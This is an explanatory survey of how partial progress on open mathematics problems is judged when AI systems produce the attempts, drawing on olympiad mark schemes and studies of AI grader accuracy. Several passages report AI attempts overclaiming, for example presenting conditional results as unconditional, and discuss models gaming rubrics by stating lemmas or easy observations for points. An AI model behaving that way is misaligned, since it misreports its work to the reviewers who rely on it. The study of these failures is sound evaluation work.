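# Judging partial progress on open problems when AI systems produce the attempts

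## What counts as partial progress on an open problem

An open problem is an exact question that nobody has yet answered with a proof. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, dating from 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes (8 = 3 + 5, 100 = 3 + 97). No one has proved it or found an exception. People who work on such problems mostly produce partial results, which are proved statements that bear on the problem without settling it, and a small number of specialists decide how much each is worth. AI systems have made that job much bigger by producing attempts in bulk. An attempt is any text that someone puts forward as work on a problem, whether it claims a full solution, part of one or a new way to state the question. Most attempts solve nothing, but some contain something worth keeping, and someone has to identify those.

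Nearly all of these attempts come from language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues and can therefore write out a mathematical argument. A model usually works inside a harness, which is software that splits up the work, calls the model many times and checks its output. The harness may matter a good deal. *OpenProblemBench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested one model, Qwen3.8-Max, on the same 82 unsolved problems in two harnesses. With one harness, 68 attempts were rated as substantial partial progress, and with the other, 59 were. Each setup was run only once, so some of the difference could be luck. The ratings came from an AI grader, a language model used to score or check attempts.

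A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a stricter kind of checker. This software accepts a proof in a formal language only if every step follows from the rules. Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue the aims their developers and users intend. Few of its open problems are stated as exactly as Goldbach's conjecture, so the tools for judging progress are easier to understand in mathematics first.

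### The kinds of contribution

Eight kinds of partial contribution turn up often enough to need names. Goldbach's conjecture supplies a small example of each.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Special case | A proof of the claim for some of the objects it covers | The conjecture holds for twice any prime, since 2p = p + p |
| Weaker bound | A proof of the claim with a worse number in it | Every even number above 2 is a sum of at most four primes (the conjecture has two) |
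| Conditional result | A proof of one statement that assumes another, itself unproved | If Goldbach was right, every odd number above 5 is a sum of three primes: subtract 3 and split the rest |
| Reduction | A proof that solving problem B would solve problem A | Twice a prime gives no trouble, so a proof for twice every composite number would finish the job |
| Reformulation | A restatement in other terms, ideally with a proof that the two are equivalent | Every whole number from 2 upward is prime or lies exactly halfway between two primes |
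| Parameterization | A recasting of the problem around a quantity, so that reviewers can rank attempts by the value they reach | Let k be the smallest number of primes that is always enough. The conjecture is k = 2, and a proof of k ≤ 4 beats a proof of k ≤ 6 |
| Barrier | A proof or strong argument that a class of methods cannot solve the problem | Testing even numbers one at a time can never prove the conjecture, because infinitely many remain |
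| Reusable lemma | A correct step inside a proof that fails elsewhere | A failed proof of the conjecture may still show correctly that a prime lies between n and 2n for every n above 1 |

The kinds overlap. The bound of four primes is also a value of the parameter k, and the same implication can be read as a conditional result or a reduction. Someone mainly interested in odd numbers will read the third row as a reduction, because proving Goldbach would settle their problem.

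How much a reduction is worth depends almost entirely on problem B. The example in the table is worth nothing, because all the difficulty was already in the numbers that are twice a composite. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the primes are spread out, shows a more useful kind of reduction. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, recounts how the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026 with Claude, Anthropic's AI system. One part of the proof derives the hypothesis from an estimate about primes in certain ranges. According to *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online map of the argument, a computer has checked this part separately, with the estimate as an explicit assumption. The estimate was the hard part, and without a proof of it this derivation would have been only a reduction.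 Other theorems had already been proved on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. plusbeauxjours' *If the Riemann Hypothesis Is Proved, What Changes?*, a fact-checking page, counts hundreds that can now drop that assumption.

### Four questions, in order

Whatever kind of contribution an attempt claims to make, a reviewer has to settle four things:

1. Is it correct?
2. Is it about the stated problem?
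3. Is it new?
4. Does it bring a solution nearer?

The order saves work, because a "no" usually makes the later questions pointless. One large trial shows how many attempts fail at each stage. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a harness around its Gemini model, on 700 questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in Thomas Bloom's online database. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's own checker passed 212 answers. Twelve were too ambiguous to mark. Of the other 200, human graders found 137 wrong and 63 correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant. Eight of those 13 questions already had solutions in the literature, which left five results that seemed new: two full solutions and three that each answered one part of a multi-part question. The team's experts thought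 none of the five was worth a research paper by itself, and put some at the level of a graduate exercise.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that 13 in 700 should not be treated as a success rate, because the 13 mix new solutions with old ones that Aletheia found in print, and nobody had independently confirmed that the 700 problems were open.

Correctness is the most straightforward of the four questions, though wrong attempts can look persuasive. Li and colleagues found that many AI attempts check a finite number of cases and then claim the result for all of them. The logarithmic integral, a formula that estimates how many primes there are below a given number, is a standard warning against this. plusbeauxjours notes that the estimate is never too low for any number up to 10<sup>19</sup>, but mathematicians have proved that it is too low for some numbers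 near 1.4 × 10<sup>316</sup>. A wrong attempt can also contain a reusable lemma, so it is better to ask the four questions of each separable claim than of the whole text.

Of Aletheia's 63 correct answers, 50 failed the second question, often because the model had picked a legitimate but unintended meaning of a technical term. Sometimes the original source was at fault. For Erdős problem 75, Aletheia correctly solved a non-trivial question that the database had copied accurately from a paper by Erdős, but Erdős's own wording turned out to be flawed. Translating a problem into a formal language can introduce further errors. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a library of open problems in Lean, separates three cases: the formalizer mistranslates a clear statement, the informal statement lacks a needed detail, or the informal statement was never what its author intended. Statement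 fidelity is whether the formal statement has the same meaning as the problem people had in mind.

Solvers also narrow or change a problem openly, and the reviewer's job is then to make sure the claim doesn't go beyond what was solved. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (2026) lists such limits. An AI result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow covers only fluid under an outside force. The solution of Erdős problem 728 answers a strengthened version, because the original wording was ambiguous. Neither is a fault, and a special case passes the second question as long as its author presents it as one.

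Feng and colleagues took longer to establish newness than correctness. They counted nine new solutions before their final literature search and five after it. Erdős problem 397 turned out to be a question from the 2012 test that selects China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad, as *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) also records. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper settles problem 1089, though its authors seem not to have noticed. Newness is also harder to establish when a language model produces the solution, because the model may reproduce an argument from its training data without credit. Lean doesn't help establish newness or catch unintended readings of a problem.

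An attempt can meet all of these criteria and still be worthless. For example, a computer could pick two random 200-digit primes, add them, and announce that the sum satisfies Goldbach's conjecture. The claim is correct, it is about the conjecture, and it is new, because almost certainly nobody has written that number down before. But it brings a proof no nearer, and neither would a million more like it, because the method starts from the primes and so could never find an even number that isn't the sum of two primes.

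Real cases are less stark. *ProofCouncil* (2026) reports on a harness that attempted open questions from researchers, mainly at ETH Zurich. Eight of its outputs contained partial progress, while four had no apparent errors but offered little of substance. *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a website with community reviews of AI attempts, has separate labels for "trivial" and "partial". It also has the labels "incorrect" and "technicality", the latter for attempts that fail the second question.

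Li and colleagues also grade the progress itself. They call a partial result trivial if it is a direct standard application or an easy special case. It is nontrivial if it gives a meaningful family of cases, an improved bound, or a useful reduction that removes part of the difficulty, and a breakthrough if it resolves a central obstacle and substantially changes the work that remains. These definitions are sensible but hard to apply consistently. Four AI graders reviewed the same attempts by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the share each rated nontrivial or better, among the attempts it did not consider solved, ranged from 71.0 to 92.5 percent.

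### Why an open problem is harder to mark than an exam

An exam marker can compare a student's work with a reference solution, a known correct answer. If that solution takes five steps and the student has managed three, two are missing. The marker may also have a mark scheme, which lists what earns or loses points in an incomplete solution to that question. Comparing work with a reference solution is less straightforward in research mathematics. *First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg et al., 2026) observes that a research question can have several correct proofs. An open problem has no reference solution, so a marker can't use one to tell whether three steps are most of a proof, a small part of one, or no part of one.

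In a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, UCLA mathematician Terence Tao compared attempting open problems to climbing cliffs in the dark. Some walls are three feet high and some are a mile, and the climber cannot tell which is which. Tao added that mathematicians can evaluate outright success or failure but have no comparable way to evaluate partial progress.

One response is to give no partial credit. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) selects 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and accepts only a Lean proof of the conjecture or of its negation. With a budget of $300 per problem, GPT-6 Astra settled two, and four other models settled none. These verdicts are about as firm as possible, but Astra's attempts at the other 66 problems earn nothing, whatever they contain. Adamczewski and Bloom concede that even a proof that one of the conjectures implies a famous open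 problem would earn nothing, though mathematicians would often consider the subject closed after such a result. The problems also turned out to vary widely in how close they were to being solved. Epoch AI's page tracking them, also titled *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), now lists 17 of the 68 as solved, and nobody could have used the August scores to predict which.

It is even harder to judge how far away a solution is when it may not exist. The first problem in Bloom's database concerns sets of whole numbers in which every subset has a different sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest member is smaller. In 1931 Erdős began asking how small the largest member N of such a set of n numbers can be, and conjectured that N is always at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>. Powers of two give a fraction of one half, and better constructions have lowered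 it to 0.22002. Erdős and Leo Moser proved a lower bound of a constant times 2<sup>n</sup>/√n, which is weaker than the conjecture by a factor of √n.

GPT-6 Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets whose largest member is below that fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>. Before then, a reviewer would have scored any improvement on the √n in the Erdős–Moser bound as a step towards a proof. The bound is still a true theorem, but it was not a step towards a proof of the conjecture, because no proof was possible. The slow fall from 0.5 to 0.22 was movement towards the correct answer.

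A parameter can be a misleading measure of progress even when the conjecture is true. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the statement that a single number Λ, the de Bruijn–Newman constant, is at most 0, so upper bounds on Λ give a natural scale for partial results. The best proved bound was 0.5 in 1950, 0.22 in 2019 and 0.2 in 2021. *Λ ≤ 0.1787854* (Gomila, 2026) lowered it to the value in its title in August 2026 with a computer-assisted proof. Judged by this scale, a full proof still looked far off, but it came three months later through the estimate about primes, without first lowering the bound further. The bound was useful for measuring progress along one line of attack, but it didn't show how close a proof was.

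### What changes when an AI system writes the attempt

All of this was true when only people wrote attempts. The first thing AI changes is the number of attempts. Aletheia went through its 700 problems in about a week, and a shortage of people able to judge the answers then slowed the project down. Finished results can also arrive in bulk. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses a mass release of AI-generated work on October 6, 2026, with claims about several famous problems. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers whose authors made substantive use of AI, found 717 entries for named open problems, 93 of them labeled "partially resolved". A language model assigned those labels from the authors' own descriptions, so they record what authors claim and don't answer any of the four questions.

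A clean, well-organised proof is also no longer evidence that its author took care. It used to be weak evidence, because producing one took weeks. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that a more serious loss is the "natural friction" human authors leave at the places they found hard, such as an apologetic remark, an unusually careful lemma or a change of notation. This friction helps readers see where to slow down, whereas AI text tends to present routine and difficult steps as equally easy.

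*Even more on AI and math* describes a problem in theoretical computer science that the writer first posed in 2015. A colleague sent the writer a solution by ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which was more than seven pages long and looked well written on the surface. The writer, an expert in exactly this area, could not find the intuition in it or keep track of the notation, and eventually decided it would be easier to prove the result again from scratch. The new proof takes two pages and establishes something slightly stronger. This is one person's experience, and knowing how the problem was resolved must have helped. Still, the AI solution was complete and probably correct, and even this expert learned little from it beyond the answer.

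Smooth writing can hide a gap between what a text claims and what it proves. Li and colleagues asked their graders to flag attempts that claimed too much, for example by presenting a conditional result as unconditional. Every grader flagged GLM-5.3-Flash, a lighter model, more often than GPT-6 Astra, but they differed widely on how often GLM-5.3-Flash overclaimed. Depending on the grader, the flagged share was 0 to 10 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 30.5 to 92.7 percent for GLM-5.3-Flash.

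A referee who doubts a step in a human proof can ask the author about it, but with an AI attempt there may be nobody to ask. Tao reports that Bloom's database and similar sites hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check, and that several were submitted by people who say they are unqualified to check them. His rule of thumb is that a result should stay unpublished unless its authors can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that a proof no human can explain is incomplete even if a proof assistant has accepted it. By this demanding standard, the disproof of Erdős's conjecture on subset sums was still incomplete when Lean accepted it, and Bloom then had to rework the argument in terms of lattices to understand it.

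## How mathematics competitions mark incomplete solutions

Mathematics competitions have scored unfinished proofs for decades, and researchers who grade AI attempts have borrowed many of their methods. The best-known contest is the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), in which school students from around the world work on six problems, each worth 7 points, over two days. The markers know at least one full solution to each problem before they start marking.

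### From a script to a score

Marking begins with a mark scheme, which graders called coordinators draft for each problem. Under the rules for IMO (2020), approving these schemes is one of the usual decisions of the Jury, the assembly of team leaders. IMO schemes are hard to find publicly, but the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), a similar contest, publishes its own. Chen (2025) explains how to write them in *Guidance for problem captains*.

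The writer of a marking scheme first tries to solve the problem, then reads the official solutions and any available student scripts. For each solution, the writer lists the main milestones, weaker versions of them, special cases that students are likely to try, and likely mistakes in otherwise complete answers. The writer then assigns points to each item and tests the draft on a few scripts. Chen doesn't expect a scheme to cover everything. The person in charge of the problem decides all the cases nobody foresaw, so that the decisions are consistent.

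The scheme also needs a rule for combining points, and the simplest is to add them. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives an additive scheme for a problem about polynomials from the 2025 US olympiad, with four steps worth 1, 2, 2 and 2 points. A script that stops after the second step can get at most 3 points, a script with a flawed proof of the final lemma can get at most 5, and a script with a small gap loses 1. Scripts get no points for working through specific examples or for stating a theorem without using it.

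Many olympiad schemes don't simply add up the points for each part. Chen describes two-part problems where either half alone is worth 2 points but both together are worth 7, which graders abbreviate as "2 + 2 = 7". A 2020 USEMO geometry problem has four items worth 1, 1, 2 and 0, but a script with all four is a complete solution and scores 7. Small items may not combine at all, or may combine only in part. If a scheme lists four opening observations at 1 point each, a student who makes all four may still get only 2. Points from different approaches never add, since half of one proof and half of another don't make a proof, so the script gets the higher of the two scores.

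When a script essentially solves the problem, markers start at 7 and deduct points for errors. The deduction for omitting a step needn't equal the credit for doing only that step. For example, a student who forgets the easy first case of a proof by induction might lose 1 point, while a student who does only that case might earn nothing.

After the exam, each team's leader and deputy read their own students' scripts, and the coordinators read them separately. The two sides then meet and agree on a mark under the scheme. This helps when a student writes in a language the coordinators can't read, or has the right idea but expresses it badly. At the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO), a sister contest, an Appeal Committee sets the final score if the two sides cannot agree. The leader gives the committee an English translation of the relevant passages. The committee must follow the approved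 scheme except in special situations, so an appeal is mostly about what the student proved rather than how much a step should be worth.

### Why middle scores are rare

Chen recommends a style of marking in which a score of 5 to 7 means the student essentially solved the problem and 0 to 2 means the student didn't. Scores of 3 and 4 are for odd cases, such as an answer so close to a solution that the grader can't see why the student failed to finish. If partial credit stays small, a student's total is roughly 7 times the number of problems solved, so a lead of more than a few points means the leading student solved more problems.

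*USA IMO/EGMO TST 2024 Statistics* (Chen, Goel and Gu, 2024) shows this pattern clearly in the scores of 50 students on a test used to select US teams. On five of the six problems, only 4 of the 250 marks were a 3 or a 4. On the other problem, 18 students got exactly 3, which suggests that one particular milestone was worth 3 points in its marking scheme.

The Putnam competition, for undergraduates in the US and Canada, takes this further. It has twelve problems, each marked out of 10, and graders hardly ever give a score from 3 to 7. They first decide whether the script is essentially a solution, then choose among 8, 9 and 10 if it is and among 0, 1 and 2 if it isn't. The reason is much the same as Chen's. A student who gets 2 points on every problem ends with 24, the same total as a student who gets 8 points for each of three solutions. Two graders are also more likely to agree on whether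 a proof works than on whether an unfinished one deserves a 4 or a 5.

The IMO gives partial credit more generously. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* (2024) lists a student who got 7, 7 and 6 on three problems and 1, 3 and 3 on the other three. The last three marks add up to 7, the same as a complete solution. The student finished with 27 points, ahead of three teammates who each had three perfect solutions.

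Chen, who runs USEMO, dislikes the trend toward giving points for many small items. In the blog post *Against exploitable rubrics* (vEnhance, 2024), Chen argues that it teaches contestants to look for these items instead of solving the problem. A student might work through n = 1, n = 2 and so on with no intention of proving the general claim. One 2018 IMO marking scheme gave a point for showing that a certain sequence could not consist of zeros, and Chen's first thought as a coach was that students would now need to be told that such remarks can earn a point. The usual counterargument is that strict marking discourages students who solve few problems, and Chen accepts some generosity on the two easiest problems for this reason.

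Encouragement matters little when the contestant is a language model, but exploitation becomes a bigger worry. A student has four and a half hours a day and has to choose between looking for small partial marks and trying to solve a problem, while a model can write down every easy observation using very little compute.

### One problem under two mark schemes

Problem 1 of USEMO (2024) shows how much a mark depends on what the scheme counts as progress. The problem starts with 1001 stacks containing 1, 2, ..., 1001 coins. Each move consists of choosing two non-empty stacks and removing from each a number of coins equal to the greatest common divisor of their sizes. No pair of stacks may be used twice. The task is to find the largest possible number of moves.

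The answer is 250,500. The first half of a proof shows how to make that many moves. The player plays the largest stack against each of the others in descending order. The two sizes are consecutive numbers each time, so exactly one coin leaves each stack. After 1,000 moves the largest stack is down to one coin and can be ignored. The other stacks that still have coins hold 1 to 999. Repeating the process gives 1000 + 998 + … + 2 = 250,500 moves.

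The second half shows that no higher total is possible. The 500 smallest stacks take part in at most 1 + 2 + … + 500 = 125,250 moves, because a stack loses at least one coin in each move. The other 501 stacks form 125,250 pairs, and each pair can be used only once. The two counts add up to 250,500.

A scheme that follows the steps of this solution might give 2 points for the first round of moves, 2 for repeating it and adding up, 1 for splitting the stacks into two groups, and 2 for the counting. The official scheme goes by the strength of the bound instead. On the first half, it gives 4 points for 250,500 moves, 2 for a method that falls short by at most a modest multiple of the number of stacks, and 1 for any method whose total grows with the square of that number. On the second half, it gives 3 points for the exact limit and 1 for any proved limit below 250,750. Three incomplete attempts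 would score as follows:

| What the student proves | Marked by steps | Marked by bound |
|---|---|---|
| The first round works and gives 1,000 moves | 2 | 0 |
| A different order of play gives 250,000 moves | 0 | 2 |
| No more than 250,750 moves are possible | 0 | 0 |

Ma and colleagues ran into this difference while building ProofBench, a set of 435 AI-written solutions to 145 competition problems with expert scores. They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write the mark schemes from reference solutions. Experts judged about 85 percent of the schemes in the final set to be reasonable. But they noticed that the schemes typically gave partial credit along the official path and missed other approaches that reach a weaker but still meaningful result, and they cited this USEMO problem as an example. Their biggest complaint was that many schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula.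 Ma and colleagues told the experts grading the solutions to use the scheme as a reference and not as a checklist, which would give the second student in the table a chance of some credit.

Marking by the bound is clearly better for that student, and it seems to suit open problems, which have no official solution to follow. However, the thresholds still depend on knowing the answer. The limit of 250,750 is only 0.1 percent too high, yet it earns no marks because the proof takes one line: there are 501,501 coins and every move removes at least two. All the difficulty is in lowering the limit by the last 250 moves. Someone who didn't know the answer couldn't tell whether this limit or a method that gives 250,000 moves was closer to it, or which was harder to improve.

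### The 7, 6, 1, 0 scale

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) omits the middle scores from the basic grading scale for IMO-ProofBench, its set of 60 olympiad-style problems for AI systems. A fully correct and rigorous solution gets 7, and one with minor errors gets 6. A mostly incorrect solution with some relevant results gets 1, and anything else gets 0. Human experts can still give any whole number from 0 to 7. Under the AI grader's instructions, reformulating the problem without substantive progress generally earns no points.

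A good reason for this rule is that restating a problem is easy, and the restatement can sound much more advanced than the original. For example, the "halfway between two primes" version of Goldbach's conjecture takes one line of algebra to derive and doesn't bring a proof any closer. If each reformulation earned a point, a model could keep producing them indefinitely. Similarly, USEMO gives no points for naming a theorem, only for applying it.

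The counterargument is that some proofs consist mainly of finding the right restatement, after which the rest is routine. Competition graders do sometimes give credit for a restatement. In a 2019 USEMO geometry problem, showing that the claim is equivalent to two lines being perpendicular is worth 1 point. Proving from the given conditions that the lines are perpendicular is worth 5, and a student who does both has solved the problem. The reformulation therefore counts as real but minor progress. Chen and the other graders could score it this way because they knew that the perpendicular lines were on the way to a solution.

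The rule seems reasonable for a competition because the words "substantive headway" allow for such cases, but it is much harder to apply to an open problem. A restatement that will lead to a proof next month may look the same today as one that will lead nowhere for ten years, and a grader who follows the rule would probably give both 0.

### Schemes for problems nobody has solved

All of these schemes divide a finished proof into steps and give each step points according to how much it contributes. Even the zero-credit items depend on having that proof, since someone has to know that an observation is a dead end before denying it credit. Schemes for open problems can't be written this way because there is no finished proof to divide.

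Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to score such problems anyway in *PACE*, a harness for research in applied mathematics, mostly optimization (the study of how to find the best value of a function efficiently). They tested it on two sets of tasks. The first set has 51 results from published papers. They graded the AI proofs of these against 331 hidden checkpoints drawn from the known proofs, which is backwards marking again, but they also accepted valid alternative arguments. The second set has six open problems, which they scored by adapting the 0-to-7 approach of Ma and colleagues.

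Each open problem has a fixed scheme that describes points on a scale from limited correct content, through substantive partial progress, to complete resolution. Reviewers identify the strongest result the attempt establishes, the conditions that result depends on and the main remaining gap. They give credit for what the result contributes to the original objective, regardless of the approach. GPT-6 Astra and human reviewers score each attempt separately under the same scheme.

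The team tried three methods on each problem, which gave 18 submissions, and the human and AI scores never differed by more than a point. Agreement was weaker when the team tested five reduced versions of PACE on one of the problems. In two cases, GPT-6 Astra's scores were two points higher than the human scores. PACE's developers also wrote the scoring criteria, though they say they did not adjust the criteria in response to PACE's results.

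Reviewers of open problems use the middle of the scale far more than competition graders do. The human reviewers gave 5 of the 18 submissions a 3 or a 4, compared with 4 of 250 marks in that range on five of the six problems in the US selection test. Reviewers of open problems have to rely on scores that competition graders avoid, and must do so without the known solution that competition graders have.

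This approach doesn't assume a particular route, so it wouldn't penalise the USEMO student with the unusual order of play. But it measures how much of the stated objective an attempt covers, not how much of the difficulty the attempt removes. One of the six problems concerns BFGS, a standard method for minimising a function. The task is to find the slowest rate at which a version of BFGS can converge, on a scale called Q-order, and to determine whether some function produces that rate. A single answer from GPT-5.6 Sol proved that the order is always at least 1, and both reviewers gave it a 4. PACE's submission found a function for which the order is exactly 1, and both gave it a 7. So the first answer had the right bound and lacked only an example that reaches it. Whether it was worth 4 points depends on how hard that example was to find, which a grader who had never seen one could only guess.

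Another of the problems, still open, is whether an extra logarithmic factor in the complexity of a certain kind of algorithm is unavoidable. PACE constructed a lower bound that doesn't settle the question. GPT-6 Astra gave it a 3, and the human reviewers gave it a 4. If the factor is avoidable, this bound may be close to the truth, and someone still has to find a faster algorithm. If the factor is unavoidable, someone has to prove a stronger lower bound, and PACE's may or may not help. The right score depends on which case is true, which nobody knows yet.

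Even a score of 7 needs careful interpretation, because it depends on what the task asked for. On a third problem, PACE obtained a fast convergence rate that holds only under an extra condition. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks, and the human reviewers gave it a 6 because of a gap in the exposition. Miao and colleagues scored it consistently, since the task explicitly allowed a conditional answer, but the same theorem would have scored lower if the task had asked for an unconditional rate.

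## How well AI graders score incomplete proofs

The close agreement between AI and human scores in the main PACE tests is based on only 18 submissions. Researchers have run much larger tests of AI graders on competition and university problems. These problems have known solutions, so attempts at them are easier to grade than attempts at an open problem.

An AI grader gives a language model the problem, the attempt, marking instructions and sometimes a reference solution, a mark scheme or both. The model works through the attempt and returns a score, an explanation and usually a list of errors. Some graders do this once, while others repeat it several times and take the average or median score. To test a grader, researchers have human experts mark the same attempts and compare the two sets of scores.

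### Measuring agreement

There are several ways to make that comparison, and they can give quite different impressions. Suppose experts and two AI graders mark four attempts out of 7:

| | Scores | Mean absolute error | Bias | Correlation | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0, 1, 2, 5 | | | | |
| Grader A | 2, 3, 4, 7 | 2 | +2 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| Grader B | 1, 0, 3, 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.83 |

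Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the grader's score and the experts'. Bias is the average of the grader's score minus the experts', so a positive bias means the grader scores higher than the experts on average. Correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line. Grader A has perfect correlation because adding 2 points to every score doesn't change the correlation.

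Weighted kappa takes the extra points into account. It starts with the average squared gap between the grader's and the expert's scores for the same attempt, which is 4 for Grader A. This is divided by the average squared gap when every grader score is paired with every expert score, which is 11. Kappa is 1 minus the result, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

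All of these measures depend on which attempts are in the test. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro mark AI solutions from MathArena, a website that tests models on recent competitions. When the model was given only the problem and the solution, its scores had a correlation of 0.66 with the human scores, but only 32 percent of them were within a point of the human score. Giving every solution the most common mark would have put 56 percent within a point.

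### With and without a reference solution

ProofBench, Ma and colleagues' set of expert-marked AI solutions, allows a direct comparison of different kinds of help. The team had six models grade the solutions with a reference solution, a mark scheme, both or neither. OpenAI's o3 was the most accurate overall:

| What o3 saw besides the problem and the solution | Mean absolute error | Bias | Within 1 point of experts |
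|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | +0.92 | 49.5% |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 | 65.3% |
| Mark scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 | 72.8% |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 | 76.5% |

The mark scheme helped more than the reference solution for all six models. Adding the reference solution to the mark scheme increased the error for every model except o3. The team's final grader, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents, runs it five times and takes the median. This lowers the error to 0.93 and puts 77.7 percent of scores within a point. Pairs of experts who marked the same solution were within a point of each other 87.5 percent of the time.

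These figures probably overstate the grader's accuracy, because the experts used the same mark schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, the error rose from 0.96 to 1.16, or to 1.20 if o3 had written the scheme. So part of the benefit comes from using the experts' division of points. The experts could also look at an AI-generated judgement before scoring, which may have brought their scores closer to the grader's.

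Mahdavi and colleagues also found that giving the grader a reference solution helps little by itself. They collected known solutions from an online forum and had the grader compare each attempt with the most similar one. This reduced the mean absolute error on the MathArena solutions only from 2.32 to 2.27. When the model also broke the known solution into steps and wrote a mark scheme from it, the error fell to 1.49.

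Two refinements of the scheme reduced the error further. One gives more points to the steps that are hardest to think of, which reduced the error to 1.33. A reviewer of an open problem would want to reward something close to this, but the model estimates the difficulty of each step by reading a finished solution. The other gives points for proving the same intermediate statements as the known solution, which reduced the error to 1.26. On 90 solutions to problems shortlisted for the IMO, the reference solution alone helped somewhat more, but adding the mark scheme again improved the grading a lot further.

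*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, in which the solutions are almost right. The team took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 US olympiad and inserted errors that should cost a chosen number of points. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions, and their agreement had a weighted kappa of 0.76. None of the 14 models in the main comparison reached 0.70, even with the reference solution and mark scheme. Without them, the best model reached 0.53. Some smaller models did worse with the extra documents, apparently because they couldn't follow the reference solution and made things up. The results may reveal little about how well models grade attempts that stall halfway, since marking those differs from marking a polished proof with one broken step.

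Giving AI graders a mark scheme doesn't stop them from being too generous either. *QEDBench* (Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) used 272 late-undergraduate and early-graduate problems. Forty-eight experts marked solutions by five models on a scale from 0 to 1, and seven models marked the same solutions using schemes the experts had refined. Claude Opus 4.5 was too generous by up to 0.18 on average, and Llama 4 Maverick by up to 0.36, which would be 2.5 points on a 7-point scale. Llama passed 90.2 percent of the solutions, while the experts passed 67.7 percent.

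Luong and colleagues' results show that a grader can be good at ranking AI models and still be poor at marking a single proof. Their automatic grader uses reference solutions and guidelines, and its scores correlate with human scores at 0.96 on the basic half of IMO-ProofBench and 0.93 on the advanced half. But these correlations compare the average scores of 14 models, and averaging over 30 problems cancels many errors on individual proofs.

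For individual proofs, the same team built IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 AI solutions scored by humans. The grader gets only the problem and the solution, and sorts the solution into one of four categories: correct (7 points), almost correct (4 to 6), partial (1 to 3) or incorrect (0). The categories are about equally common, so guessing would be right about 25 percent of the time. The best model, o3, was right 54.0 percent of the time.

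Most of the graders in these studies date from 2025 or early 2026, and newer models probably grade better. In Ma and colleagues' tests, the choice of model mattered more than which documents it was given. But the four AI graders in *OpenProblemBench* disagreed widely about attempts by the much newer GPT-6 Astra.

### Which scores are least reliable

When AI graders have no reference solution, their largest errors are at the low end of the scale. Mahdavi and colleagues' single-prompt grader almost never gave a score below 3. It therefore tended to overrate solutions that deserved 0 to 4 points, but usually gave about the right score to those that deserved 5 or more. It could distinguish complete proofs from incomplete ones, but could not distinguish a little progress from none. Few of the solutions deserved scores from 2 to 6, so there is little evidence about how well it grades in the middle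 of the scale.

Without help, o3 overscored ProofBench solutions worth 0 to 2 points by an average of 1.7 points. Luong and colleagues' grader had reference solutions and guidelines, but its most common mistake was still confusing incorrect solutions with partial ones.

A likely reason is that a grader can reject a proof by finding one serious error, but to decide between 1 point and 3, it has to judge whether the correct parts make progress towards a proof, which is difficult if the model couldn't complete the argument itself. Ma and colleagues found some support for this explanation. When o3 graded without help, it gave an average of 1.4 points too many on problems it couldn't solve well.

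AI graders can give a flawed proof too many points because it looks sophisticated. Without help, o3 called one solution to a 2022 Putnam problem essentially correct and gave it 7 points. With the reference solution and mark scheme, it found that a key inequality was false and gave 1 point. Ma and colleagues examined the 20 largest disagreements of this kind, and in 80 percent of them the solution looked sophisticated but contained a fundamental logical error.

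Attempts at open problems combine all of these difficulties. Most deserve a low score, there is no reference solution, and the grader usually can't solve the problem.

### Credit for stating a lemma

The experts' biggest complaint about ProofBench's AI-written mark schemes was that they gave credit for merely stating a lemma or formula. Giving a student a point for this is defensible, since stating the right lemma means they have at least worked out what needs proving. But a language model may remember the lemma from its training data, or list ten plausible lemmas, one of which happens to be on the scheme.

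On an open problem, proving a result can be far harder than stating it. Suppose a marking scheme for the Riemann hypothesis gave 2 points for stating the estimate about primes that the proof relies on, 2 for deriving the hypothesis from that estimate and 3 for proving the estimate. An attempt that stated the estimate as a "lemma" without proving it, then derived the hypothesis, would get 4 out of 7 with most of the work still to do.

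This is a flaw in the mark schemes, so a grader that follows them will reproduce it. ProofGrader also makes a related mistake of its own. Ma and colleagues examined 50 solutions on which at least two of its five runs differed from the expert score by 2 or more points. Some had received high scores because their sections and lemmas closely matched the mark scheme, even though the central claim was false. In others, ProofGrader had treated a false step as a missing explanation and deducted too few points.

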